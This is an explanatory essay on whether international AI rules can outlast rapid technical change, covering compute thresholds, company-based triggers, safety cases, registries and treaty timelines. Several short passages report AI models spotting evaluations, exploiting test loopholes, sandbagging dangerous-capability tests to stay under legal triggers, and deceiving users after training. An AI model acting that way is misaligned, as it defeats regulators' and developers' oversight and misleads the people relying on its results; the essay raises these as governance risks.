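# Do the Features of AI That Rules Depend On Change Too Fast for International Regulation?

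## The pacing objection, the reply to it, and what an AI rule can be aimed at

The pacing objection is the claim that artificial intelligence changes so fast that international rules will be out of date by the time they apply. People raise it against both treaties and looser agreements between governments. It mostly concerns general-purpose AI, models that can do a wide variety of tasks, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents. The usual reply is that although models change within months, a rule can refer to things that change more slowly, such as the companies that build the models and the data centers they use.

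Few people dispute that AI is changing quickly. They disagree about whether anyone can write rules that will still work as it changes. On November 24, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that AI is reshaping economies, societies and security faster than institutions can adapt, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He took this as a reason to act, and asked states to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods for evaluating and verifying their risks.

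### Where the objection comes from

The worry is older than current AI. In 1980 David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society can still steer it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) describes a related "pacing problem", in which science and technology sped up over several decades while legislatures, agencies and courts slowed down.

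These are separate complaints, because Collingridge's is about a lack of knowledge, which passing laws faster would not fix. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe much the same problem for AI, which they call the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data leave society exposed. An outdated rule can also do harm. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, warn that prescriptive rules for a new technology risk locking early assumptions into law.

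The European Union's AI Act is the standard example of the pacing problem. The European Commission's 2021 proposal dealt with AI systems built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. ChatGPT was released during the negotiations, and in the last weeks of talks in December 2023, negotiators were still disagreeing about how to treat the most advanced models. Tekla Emborg, who recounts this history in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), saw two remedies, faster oversight or slower technology. Even some leaders of AI companies have since supported slowing down. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that by September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called on developers to "pace the frontier" until safety work and independent oversight catch up, and that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed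 the idea without helping to work out the details. The reply to the pacing objection is to change what the rule refers to, which requires neither faster oversight nor slower technology.

### How developers build a model

Developers build a general-purpose model in stages. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns patterns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Post-training is everything developers do to the model afterwards, including reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs. Heavy use of reinforcement learning produces reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

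Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, and 10^26 FLOP is a hundred million billion billion operations. The similar term FLOPS means floating-point operations per second and measures a chip's speed. Inference compute is the computing a trained model uses when it answers or acts. The same model often does better on a hard problem with more inference compute.

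Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. It rises when researchers find better methods, so the same capability needs less compute. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers set during training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify it.

### The parts of a rule

A short invented rule shows where speed can do its damage:

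> A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must run Test T before release to find out whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. Inspectors may read the company's data center records to confirm the amount of training compute.

The rule has three parts: a trigger, which determines whom it covers (companies that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP); a duty, which is what those companies must do (run Test T); and a means of checking (the inspectors with their records). Each part has its own target, the thing in the world that its words refer to, and each part can become outdated while the others still work.

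The trigger here is a compute threshold, a fixed amount of training compute above which a rule applies; the EU's Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. Training compute is a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for something harder to measure, in this case capability. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* gives the reasons for choosing it: training compute tracks capability, it is fairly easy to define and verify, and a threshold set among the most expensive models leaves small developers alone. But the threshold becomes outdated if developers learn to get dangerous capability from less training compute. An early sign came in September 2024, when the US developer OpenAI released a reasoning model called o1 together with a much smaller one, o1-mini. As Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, o1-mini could beat many leading models at coding and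 mathematics, yet it would almost certainly have fallen below the 10^26 threshold in a California bill that the state's governor vetoed that same month. The threshold can also fail in the other direction. As compute gets cheaper, ordinary models cross it, and inspectors spend their time on companies that no longer matter much.

Even if the trigger still covers the right companies, test T may become saturated, meaning that leading models all score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Models may also start to notice when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, along with models exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. In either case the duty is outdated, and adjusting the number in the trigger would not fix it.

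The checking can also fail by itself, because inspectors can't confirm the total unless they know what counts towards it. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the computing used to generate artificial training data, or a training run that crashed and restarted from an earlier point. An answer that is clear one year may create a loophole two years later, once developers have moved work from one stage to another.

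The parts of a rule can also be repaired separately. The trigger could become entity-based, covering a company because of what it is or spends, regardless of any one model's properties. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI. The rule would then no longer depend on counting operations, but Test T would stay the same. They also describe the reverse arrangement, in which a single model above 10^26 FLOP triggers duties covering all of the developer's conduct, including its security and internal governance. So it is incomplete to call a rule obsolete without saying which part is.

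### The five targets that are said to be slow

The reply proposes five kinds of target:

- Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability then available. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect these companies and their spending to change far less quickly than their models do.
- Computing infrastructure, which means chip factories, data centers and the power supply that feeds them.
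- Evaluation processes: the practice of testing a model before release, as opposed to any particular test. Testing institutions, public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belong here.
- Safety-case duties. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular use. The rule requires the developer to make the argument and leaves its content open.
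- Broad risk categories. Bengio and colleagues, for example, sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

These targets serve different purposes in a rule. Developers and infrastructure are mostly candidates for the trigger, and inspectors can also visit infrastructure. Evaluation and safety cases are duties, and risk categories define which risks those duties cover. A rule that takes its trigger from this list but ties its duty to last year's benchmark solves at most half of the pacing problem, because the duty can still go out of date.

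### A slow feature and a stable link to risk

The usual reply has a gap. A rule that relies on a proxy keeps working only if the feature it names stays recognizable and stays connected to the danger. A feature's slow change guarantees only that it stays recognizable. A data center may stand for decades, but what developers can do with the chips inside it changes every year.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a worrying capability takes 10^26 FLOP of training when governments sign an agreement, and that they set the compute threshold there. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every year, the same capability will take an eighth as much compute after three years, or 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors could still measure compute as well as before, but a developer could build what the rule was meant to catch while staying far below the unchanged threshold.

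CSET defends training compute as a proxy for capability, but says the strong correlation between the two holds "for a given type of AI model". When the type changes, the correlation has to be established again. Caputo (2025) makes a similar argument about pre-training. Regulators could tell which companies were scaling it up by tracking the resources it took, and could roughly predict the resulting capability from "scaling laws", which relate a model's inputs to its performance. Rules that assume this become less reliable if pre-training stops being the main way to improve models, and in early 2025 Caputo saw growing evidence that it was stopping. That forecast looks too strong, since Bengio and colleagues found a year later that larger initial training runs still improve models. But they also found that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from extra computing at the time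 of use, which supports a weaker version of the argument. Regulators can still track the resources used in pre-training, but those resources are becoming a less accurate measure of capability.

Even if the leading companies are the same five years from now, a rule aimed at them will miss part of the danger if models well behind the frontier become able to help with a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this limit in their own proposal and say they have no very good answer for how to regulate the rest. Open-weight models make the problem harder because the people who run and modify them may not be companies at all. Similarly, a testing institution can keep its staff and legal powers even after its tests stop giving meaningful results.

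A rule could also name the danger directly instead of using a proxy, with a trigger such as "any model that can deceive its developer". This trigger would be closely linked to risk, but researchers still dispute what such properties are and how to measure them. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that it would give developers a reason not to look for the property in their own models. There seems to be a trade-off, since the features closest to the danger tend to be contested and quick to change, while those that change slowly tend to be less closely linked to it. Safety-case duties are an attempt to avoid this trade-off by requiring the developer to argue afresh, for each system, how its features relate to the danger. Someone must then be competent to judge the argument, and the expertise this requires also changes over time.

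### Treaty years and model generations

A model generation is the step from a leading developer's flagship model to its successor. OpenAI published its report on GPT-4 in March 2023 and released o1 eighteen months later. Within months, it released o3-mini, which matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding. A generation now usually takes well under a year.

Treaties can take years to negotiate and bring into force. KEI's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* lists how long 50 treaties took to go from agreement to legal force. The average was 4.1 years for the 29 treaties on intellectual property and 3.4 years for the other 21. The median for those 21 was only 1.9 years, so a few slow cases pull the average up. The Paris Agreement on climate change took less than eleven months, from December 2015 to November 2016, according to WIPO's dates. None of these figures includes negotiation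 time. In testimony on openparliament.ca, a witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the first discussions of a treaty on conventional arms transfers took place in 2000–2002, followed by ten more years of work and then intensive negotiations in 2012–13.

After that, the treaty has to last. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) between the United States and the Soviet Union had a term of 15 years and could be extended five years at a time. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls START perhaps the closest precedent for a treaty limiting AI. Other agreements lasted longer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) mentions the 1947 trade agreement GATT, which a successor replaced in 1994, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the United States left in 2019.

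Even at a slow pace of one model generation a year, three generations would pass during KEI's average wait of 3.4 years, and fifteen during START's first term. A rule meant to work "several model generations" after agreement therefore has to hold for at least three to five years, and a treaty on the START pattern would need to hold for far longer. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that some writers think AI treaties are infeasible in the short to medium term and would rather coordinate through existing institutions. That could shorten the wait before a rule applies, but the rule would go out of date just as quickly afterwards.

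People who accept all these dates still disagree about what follows. Some hold that the supposedly slow targets also change fast, so re-aiming rules at them gains little. Others hold that companies, buildings and general duties last much longer than models, and that rules based on them can too. A third group blames politics, saying that governments delay, weaken or abandon rules well before technology makes them outdated. A fourth expects automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI systems with little human labor, to end whatever slowness there has been. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that such automation will dramatically accelerate AI progress before 2030.

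## The case that the things rules aim at also change fast

Changing a rule's target helps only if the new target changes more slowly than the old one, and lawmakers have to choose it before they can know whether it will. Critics doubt that they can choose well. They point to laws whose targets governments had to change within a few years, and they argue that the rules least affected by technical change also require the least of developers.

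### Official statements about speed

Bengio and colleagues write that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Policymakers therefore struggle to write rules that deal with new risks and still work after later changes.

In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a panel of 40 experts to assess AI. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) reports the length of software task that an AI agent can finish by itself, measured by how long a human expert would take. That length doubled about every 6.6 months until October 2024 and about every 4.6 months afterwards. If the faster rate held through three years of negotiations, agents would handle tasks more than 200 times as long at the end of the talks as at the start. Some of the panel's figures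 were soon out of date. In July 2026 it gave 45% as the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test that researchers designed to be hard for general-purpose models. By November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2% for a model with access to tools.

People who favor slower targets already accept that capabilities change quickly. But the panel also found that the kind of thing that needs oversight is changing. AI agents plan and act with tools such as web browsers, often with little supervision. The panel concluded that institutions built to oversee static models, or software that keeps a person involved, are not suited to agents. It wants evaluators to examine the whole deployed system, including its tools, environment and users. A rule that applies to a model once, before release, may therefore cover the wrong thing even though its wording still makes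 sense.

Guterres made much the same point to governments in Geneva on July 6, 2026, saying that existing institutions were built for machines that follow commands and are not ready for machines that decide (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He didn't think governments should wait for the technology to settle, and had told them "Do not wait" when he launched the panel's report five days earlier (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). The panel wrote that most of the necessary instruments already exist and that the open question is how to apply them.

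These statements are good evidence that AI is changing faster than governments are responding. They are not fully independent, because Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, whose findings Guterres was presenting. They also don't settle whether a rule aimed at companies or data centers would go out of date as quickly as one aimed at models.

### Leicht's argument that lawmakers keep missing

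Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, goes further in *A Moving Target*, an essay he published in July 2025, the morning after US senators voted 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. He thought they were right to drop it, but that supporters of regulation had struggled to say what they wanted instead because nobody knew what form advanced AI would take.

Leicht's main example is the EU's AI Act. Negotiators had only just shifted its focus from particular uses of AI to general-purpose models, with a compute threshold and duties to meet before release. Developers then turned to reasoning models, which gain much of their ability from inference compute, and to releasing models in frequent steps. Leicht says this made the threshold and the pre-release duties confusing and burdensome, so officials had to adjust again through a Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply.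 He adds that the leading models of 2025 would have been hard to classify under SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that legislators had written only a year earlier.

Lawmakers probably could not have seen these changes coming. The most visible early sign would be where companies put their computing power, but Leicht thinks outsiders can learn little from this, because the best chips are good at most kinds of AI work and owners can split up a cluster and rent out the parts. Outsiders who tracked the chips would not have foreseen reasoning models. Research papers are also an unreliable guide. Some ideas take years to matter, like the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Others stay unknown to outsiders until a developer puts them in a product.

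Lawmakers could instead wait to see how AI affects jobs, economic growth and safety. That would work if the effects grew gradually, but Leicht expects them to jump. Systems might stay just short of transformative ability for many months, until a fairly small improvement lets them speed up AI research or greatly extend what people can do, for good or ill. Rules would matter most in the months right after such a jump, before there are statistics about its effects.

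Leicht then considers two ways to write rules without knowing the next technical approach, the first of which is to make the rules independent of the approach. This resembles the long-standing legal principle of technology neutrality. *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* (Ojanen, 2025) describes that principle as regulating the broad effects of technologies rather than the technologies themselves. Leicht would like to see several rules of this kind in law, including whistleblower protection, reporting requirements, safety and security protocols, and evaluation by outsiders, partly because they would help policymakers find out which technical approach is winning. But he finds them too limited to deal with the largest problems. Even liability depends on the technology, since it is easier to decide who is responsible for an ordinary product than for an agent that acted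 on its own.

He also thinks thin rules are bad politics. Advocates who call AI the riskiest invention in history but ask only for reporting requirements give politicians little reason to take up the cause, because a politician who wants to be known for an issue usually wants to offer a solution.

The other way is an if-then rule, which legislators pass now but which takes effect only when some condition is met. For example, a law might impose strict security requirements once any model passes a certain score on a test of hacking ability. Leicht thinks such rules look elegant in theory but would do very badly in practice. If the condition is vague, such as the judgment of an expert panel, companies can't tell when the law will apply to them. If it is precise, developers can manipulate it. They might train a model specifically for the test, or have it deliberately score low, which researchers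 call sandbagging, so that the law doesn't apply to a dangerous model. The law's sponsor would also get little credit for it, since it wouldn't take effect for years and might never do so.

Leicht concludes that nobody yet knows enough to pass comprehensive AI regulation. He still opposed a moratorium, because governments might suddenly need to act and because useful lighter rules were available.

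### Caputo on what regulators would lose

Leicht mostly asks whether lawmakers can aim rules at the right features of AI. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains what regulators lose when the technical approach changes after they have done so. Large-scale pre-training made AI development fairly transparent and roughly predictable, and it kept the industry concentrated because few companies could afford the largest training runs. In Caputo's account, regulators came to rely on all three conditions, sometimes without writing them into law.

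Under Article 51 of the EU's Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if evaluations show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that it does. A model that crosses the Act's compute threshold is presumed to qualify. This is flexible on paper, but Caputo argues that officials do not have the staff to evaluate every general-purpose model, so they will rely on the threshold and on already knowing which few companies to watch. For example, the Commission can decide that the law covers a new model whenever OpenAI builds one. Watching a few known companies would stop working if many more could build such models.

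Caputo describes how the leading developers might lose their lead. Developers could run short of good training data. He cites an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of text, and leading models already used about 15 trillion. If pre-training reached a ceiling and other methods did not improve overall capability much, others would catch up with the leaders. The leaders would also buy fewer chips for pre-training, so computing would get cheaper for newcomers. Researchers might leave to found rival companies, and investors, no longer able to predict what a bigger training run would achieve, might spread their money across many small investments. Regulators would then have to oversee many more developers with the same staff.

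He presents this as one possibility. Reasoning models also give an advantage to companies with a lot of computing power, and so does artificial training data, which developers generate with existing models. In that case the big companies would keep their lead.

So far, the second outcome looks closer to what has happened. In July 2026 the United Nations panel reported that only a handful of organizations had trained frontier models. In 2025, US institutions had produced 59 notable models, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Counts by country don't show whether the same companies stay in front, but they don't suggest the crowded field that Caputo feared.

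Transparency has declined more. Regulators can still locate large clusters of chips, but the panel found that government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. Bengio and colleagues add that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any they offer the public. Predictability is harder to judge. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad well before many experts had expected, but experts can misjudge when AI will reach a milestone even if the scaling laws hold.

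Caputo's proposals for replacing the old approach show how hard it is to find another good target. Regulators could count all the computing a model uses, including inference, and require cloud companies to report unusually heavy use. This would mean looking into what customers are doing, and it would fail if dangerous work didn't need unusual amounts of computing. Regulators could also restrict sensitive data, such as data useful for biological research, but that helps only if the data turns out to be essential. Caputo thinks controlling research ideas would rarely work, since the Chinese company DeepSeek reproduced OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. Like the old approach, each of these proposals relies on a guess about which technical methods will matter. Caputo has more confidence in greater transparency and more expert regulators, which depend less on such guesses.

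### Triggers, duties and the cost of a bad aim

Most of the failures cited in both arguments involve triggers. The EU's lawmakers had trouble deciding which systems and models to cover, and the California bill's weak point was its threshold. The EU Act's main duties for the most advanced models have held up better. Developers must assess serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents, and these duties still make sense when a model starts to use more inference compute. Even Caputo, who criticizes the Act's triggers, recommends building on its requirement that companies investigate their models' risks and explain how they will reduce them.

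Duties tied to a particular moment are an exception. A single check before release made more sense when developers trained a model, released it and left it mostly unchanged. Such a check reveals less about a model that its developer updates often, or that becomes more capable when a customer gives it new tools.

The measures Leicht accepts are nearly all duties too, and each still needs a trigger to determine who must comply. But a poorly chosen trigger does much more harm with some duties than with others. Whistleblower protection places little burden on a company with nothing to hide, so a law could cover every AI developer above a modest size, even if size is only a rough guide to which companies matter. If the duty were months of outside testing before each release, the same trigger would burden many harmless companies. Leicht's objection therefore has force mainly against heavy duties.

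He seems too quick to assume that a rule without technical detail must demand little. A law could impose a heavy duty by forbidding release until outside experts accept the developer's evidence of safety, without specifying the kind of evidence. The main difficulty would be finding the experts, since the UN panel reports that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to follow the changes in AI.

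The record on if-then rules is mixed. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and several developers' frameworks include if-then commitments. The panel says that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed their internal risk thresholds, so a condition set in advance can lead to action. But the developers chose those thresholds themselves and nobody outside verifies them, so Leicht's worry about manipulation remains. The panel also says that models able to recognize a test could lower their scores on dangerous tasks, whether or not they are instructed to. Leicht's political objection, that legislators want voters to see results, may matter less between countries, because a government negotiating a treaty might find a duty easier to accept if it does not apply yet.

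Leicht may also have underrated how well people can foresee technical change, at least over a short period. In the same essay, he wrote that AI seemed to be heading toward agents that work for long stretches, are trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, use a lot of inference compute, and are useful first in software engineering. A year later, the panel described AI in much the same way. A law based on his description would probably have fitted the technology for its first year. But one good forecast over one year is little evidence that people can foresee change over the life of a treaty.

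Legislators can also let officials revise a rule as the technology changes. The EU has tried this in Article 51, which requires the Commission to keep the article's criteria up to date. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* finds that EU laws contain review clauses, monitoring obligations and powers to amend details, but that the capacity to act on what the monitoring reveals is missing. The Commission can at least make some changes without reopening the whole law. Countries that sign a treaty would have to negotiate each revision among themselves, or agree at the start to let another body make changes that bind them.

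## The case that rules can be aimed at things that change slowly

Countries could avoid most of those negotiations if they agreed on a rule that seldom needed revising. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest argument that lawmakers can write one, though they have US law in mind and say little about treaties. They want facts about the company to trigger the rule, a position they reach by rejecting the two more familiar options of regulating AI models or regulating what people do with them.

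### Why they reject models and uses

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the law relies on proxies all the time, but they object to training compute because it is becoming a poorer proxy, a problem that an agency could not fix by updating the threshold. They also expect it to become even harder to say which models the threshold should cover. A developer might use a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient design, then use that design to train a new model below it. A regulator would have to decide whether the new model counts because a model above the threshold helped design it, and whether the answer changes if human researchers supplied half the idea.

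Some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or quietly abolish an internal safety check. Two models can also be riskier together than apart, for example if one is a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and the other is a weak model that has it. A rule based on examining models one by one would miss these dangers.

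Regulating uses means attaching duties to particular applications, such as screening job applicants. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this comes too late for some of the most serious risks. If a model learns to deceive people during training, its users probably won't be able to tell, and may be the ones deceived. Legislators would also have to foresee how people will use a technology that has so many uses. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI systems that affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, an employer who only advertised a job on social media might have had to write one, because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement.

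### A trigger based on spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger is $1 billion in "covered" research and development spending, which a developer either spent in the previous calendar year or plans to spend in the current one. Covered work is on models that learn from broad data and are meant to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above a typical human level. The definition mentions deep neural networks only as an example, so a company that switched to another kind of machine learning would still fall under the rule. They count five to ten US firms at the frontier.

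Ball and Ramakrishnan support the idea by comparing how the US regulates drugs and banks. Regulators approve drugs one at a time, which works because drug development is slow and changes little from year to year, and a manufacturer can rarely make a pill more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Banks change their products often and serve customers continuously, so a failure inside the bank can make a safe product risky overnight. Much of US financial regulation therefore applies to the institution, often according to its size. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, because developers keep running and changing their systems after release, and a security failure in one system can spread to others.

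Research on financial regulation suggests that this comparison holds for only some of the risks. *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (2022) recommends rules for firms where a firm's failure causes its activities to fail, and rules for activities where an activity can fail even though the firms are sound. Theft of an unreleased model or sabotage by an employee fits the first description. A stranger using a published open-weight model to plan an attack fits the second, because the harm occurs even though nothing has gone wrong inside the developer. The paper recommends combining both kinds of rule, and Ball and Ramakrishnan also leave some room for rules about models and uses. *Fintech regulation* (2021), written as technology companies were moving into finance, supports them on one point, as it found a strong case for relying more on entity-based rules.

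The argument depends on the claim that frontier companies and their spending are likely to change "far less quickly" than their models. If so, legislators would rarely need to adjust the trigger, and those without technical training could more easily tell when a change was needed. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer no measurements to support this claim. For example, they don't use the historical record to count how many companies have joined or left the frontier.

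The dollar figure is less settled than the idea. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft federal law, set the line at $1 billion in spending over any 36 months, an average of about $333 million a year. California used revenue instead. The state's strictest duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). An earlier version of the bill set the revenue figure at $100 million. A committee analysis from the California Assembly lists the increase among several changes that legislators made to satisfy opponents, so it was not a response to a change in AI.

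Rules based on spending cover different companies from rules based on revenue. A new laboratory with $2 billion from investors and no product to sell would meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger as soon as it planned to spend half the money in a year, but it would not face California's strictest duties. Even so, Maldonado reports in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that New York and Illinois have adopted California's language, which combines compute and revenue, and that a draft federal bill uses it too.

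A trigger based on the company also makes some duties easier to write. Developers constantly adjust models, combine them and connect them to other software, so a law that requires a report on each "new model" has to say how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the company report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in the systems it trains, stores or runs. The company would also report any major decision it makes between those dates that seriously increases the risk.

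SB 53 uses both methods. Developers must publish a report with each new or "substantially modified" frontier model, and it may be disputed which modifications are substantial. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A change in how developers release models would disrupt the quarterly duty much less than the duty to publish reports.

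### Rules about procedure

Another way to make a rule last is to set a procedure and leave the technical content open. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, calls such laws "process-based rather than substantive". Her main example is a national registry of frontier models. Developers would have to tell the government, in confidence, how large a model is, what data went into it, how they tested it and what they know about its capabilities and risks. The law would not require any particular test or result. Business customers would have to check that a model is registered before using it, much as employers check that a new worker may legally work in the country. Officials could stop most commercial use of a dangerous model by suspending its registration.

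Hadfield would register AI agents too, so that anyone harmed by one could find out whom to sue. Companies already have to name someone who will accept legal papers on their behalf. Registers of people, land and companies have lasted for centuries while economies changed, which is some reason to expect a registry of AI to last. But unlike a plot of land, a model can change every week, so officials would have to decide when an altered model needs a new entry, which is the problem Ball and Ramakrishnan hoped to avoid.

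The threshold that triggers registration would not change slowly either. When Hadfield and two co-authors proposed the registry in 2023, they suggested a threshold just beyond GPT-4, then the largest model available, and expected it to move. They meant it to mark the point where governments stop understanding what companies are building, and did not claim that danger begins there. Because developers would only have to disclose information, a threshold that had become too low would burden them fairly little.

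She also proposes "regulatory markets", which separate a lasting goal from the methods of meeting it. A government might require that a model not increase the risk of a non-state group developing a biological weapon beyond the risk from existing non-AI tools. Licensed private firms would compete to turn this goal into tests and requirements for developers, and the government would withdraw the license of any firm whose methods failed. The goal could stay in force for years while the tests changed every few months.

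This works best where officials can count results, as with accidents involving self-driving cars, but they can't wait for biological attacks to find out whether a testing firm is competent. Hadfield acknowledges that current methods of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful, are largely ad hoc and keep changing.

### What experts think of technology-neutral law

Technology-neutral law rests on similar reasoning and has a longer record. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that the EU's telecommunications rules have so far adapted to large changes in technology, although legislators have become less committed to applying them flexibly. General wording doesn't guarantee that a law will adapt, however. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) argues that parts of the EU's AI Act risk locking in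 particular technologies and business arrangements, because the Act is based on a simpler supply chain than AI products already have.

Ojanen and colleagues also surveyed 29 European specialists in AI policy in two rounds in mid-2024. They used a Policy Delphi, which collects experts' judgments and reasons over several questionnaires to map their disagreements. In the first round, 81% thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. One academic disagreed with the premise, calling it "an old argument and not universally true", and said the purpose of regulation is to set out values that new technologies must meet.

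The second round asked what would keep the EU's AI rules up to date:

| Measure | Rated somewhat or very important |
|---|---|
| Enough resources for enforcement | 84% |
| Updating the law through delegated and implementing acts, which don't require a new law | 78% |
| A technology-neutral definition of AI | 61% |

Only 18 people answered this question, so the gap between enforcement and neutral wording is four people. Three of the 29 experts worked in industry, and the survey closed before OpenAI released o1. The written comments may be more useful than the percentages. One respondent thought a technology-neutral definition of AI might be "a red herring". Another expected the Act's success with general-purpose AI to depend more on how European institutions perform than on its text. Ojanen and colleagues conclude that staff and political commitment matter more than careful drafting. If they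 are right, aiming a rule at something that changes slowly can keep it relevant, but the rule will still achieve little without people to enforce it.

### Small developers, split companies and vague duties

The most serious objection to company-based rules remains that they miss smaller developers. California's legislators conceded in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Distillation is one way this could happen, according to Maldonado. A developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and the small model can acquire much of the larger one's behavior at a fraction of the cost.

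Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that governments would still need to oversee the leading companies, because the most powerful models will carry risks of their own. If only a few firms behind the frontier had dangerous models, a separate company-based rule might cover them. If such models were everywhere, Ball and Ramakrishnan would favor heavy spending on protecting critical infrastructure. They also mention restrictions on owning or using powerful models, but worry that these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international coordination. This is a good defense of company-based rules as one part of a larger system, but it doesn't show that those rules would be enough.

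Defining the frontier in relative terms does not solve this problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a model or system as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available. That definition keeps up with progress automatically, but a model that can help someone make a weapon in 2026 will be just as able to do so in 2028, when it may no longer count as frontier AI.

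A company might also divide its research among several affiliates so that none of them spends enough to trigger the rule. The reply to this objection is stronger, because courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect evasion to be obvious among so few firms. Ball's draft law adds together the spending of affiliates under common control, and counts a 25% voting interest as control. SB 53 likewise combines affiliates' revenue.

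These solutions would be harder to use in a treaty. Ball's draft measures spending by US accounting rules, which other countries would have to accept or translate into their own. Inspectors might also struggle to see the accounts of an affiliate in a country that hasn't signed.

The remaining objection is that a duty general enough to last may be too vague to enforce. "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" will not go out of date, but a developer can't easily tell what it requires. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) accept that broad principles give companies less certainty and cost more to enforce. They still recommend starting with principles, because nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules, and detailed rules would soon be outdated and might encourage box-ticking. Regulators and outside experts would closely monitor how developers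 comply, and the requirements would become more specific as knowledge improved. This plan assumes that regulators can judge company safety practices that they couldn't have designed themselves.

SB 53 deals with vagueness by making large developers supply the detail. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. This gives the state something definite to enforce, but the developer decides how demanding the framework is. The developer can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

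## What changed in AI between 2023 and 2026 and how it affected compute thresholds

The use of a compute threshold to identify frontier models goes back to October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Two months later, EU negotiators settled on 10^25 FLOP for the AI Act. California's SB 1047 returned to 10^26 in 2024, and SB 53 still uses that threshold but adds a revenue test for its strictest duties.

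At that time most people assumed that pre-training took about 99% of a model's training compute, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. The size of the pre-training run was therefore a good guide to what the model could do. Four developments have since weakened that connection: reasoning models, heavy use of inference compute, distillation into small models, and agents that work for long periods or in teams. All four make compute thresholds a less reliable trigger for rules, and some also complicate the duties the rules impose or the checking of compliance.

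### Reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on September 12, 2024, about two weeks before California's governor vetoed SB 1047. o1's score on a difficult mathematics test rose both when OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning and when the finished model used more compute on each problem, neither of which makes the pre-training run larger.

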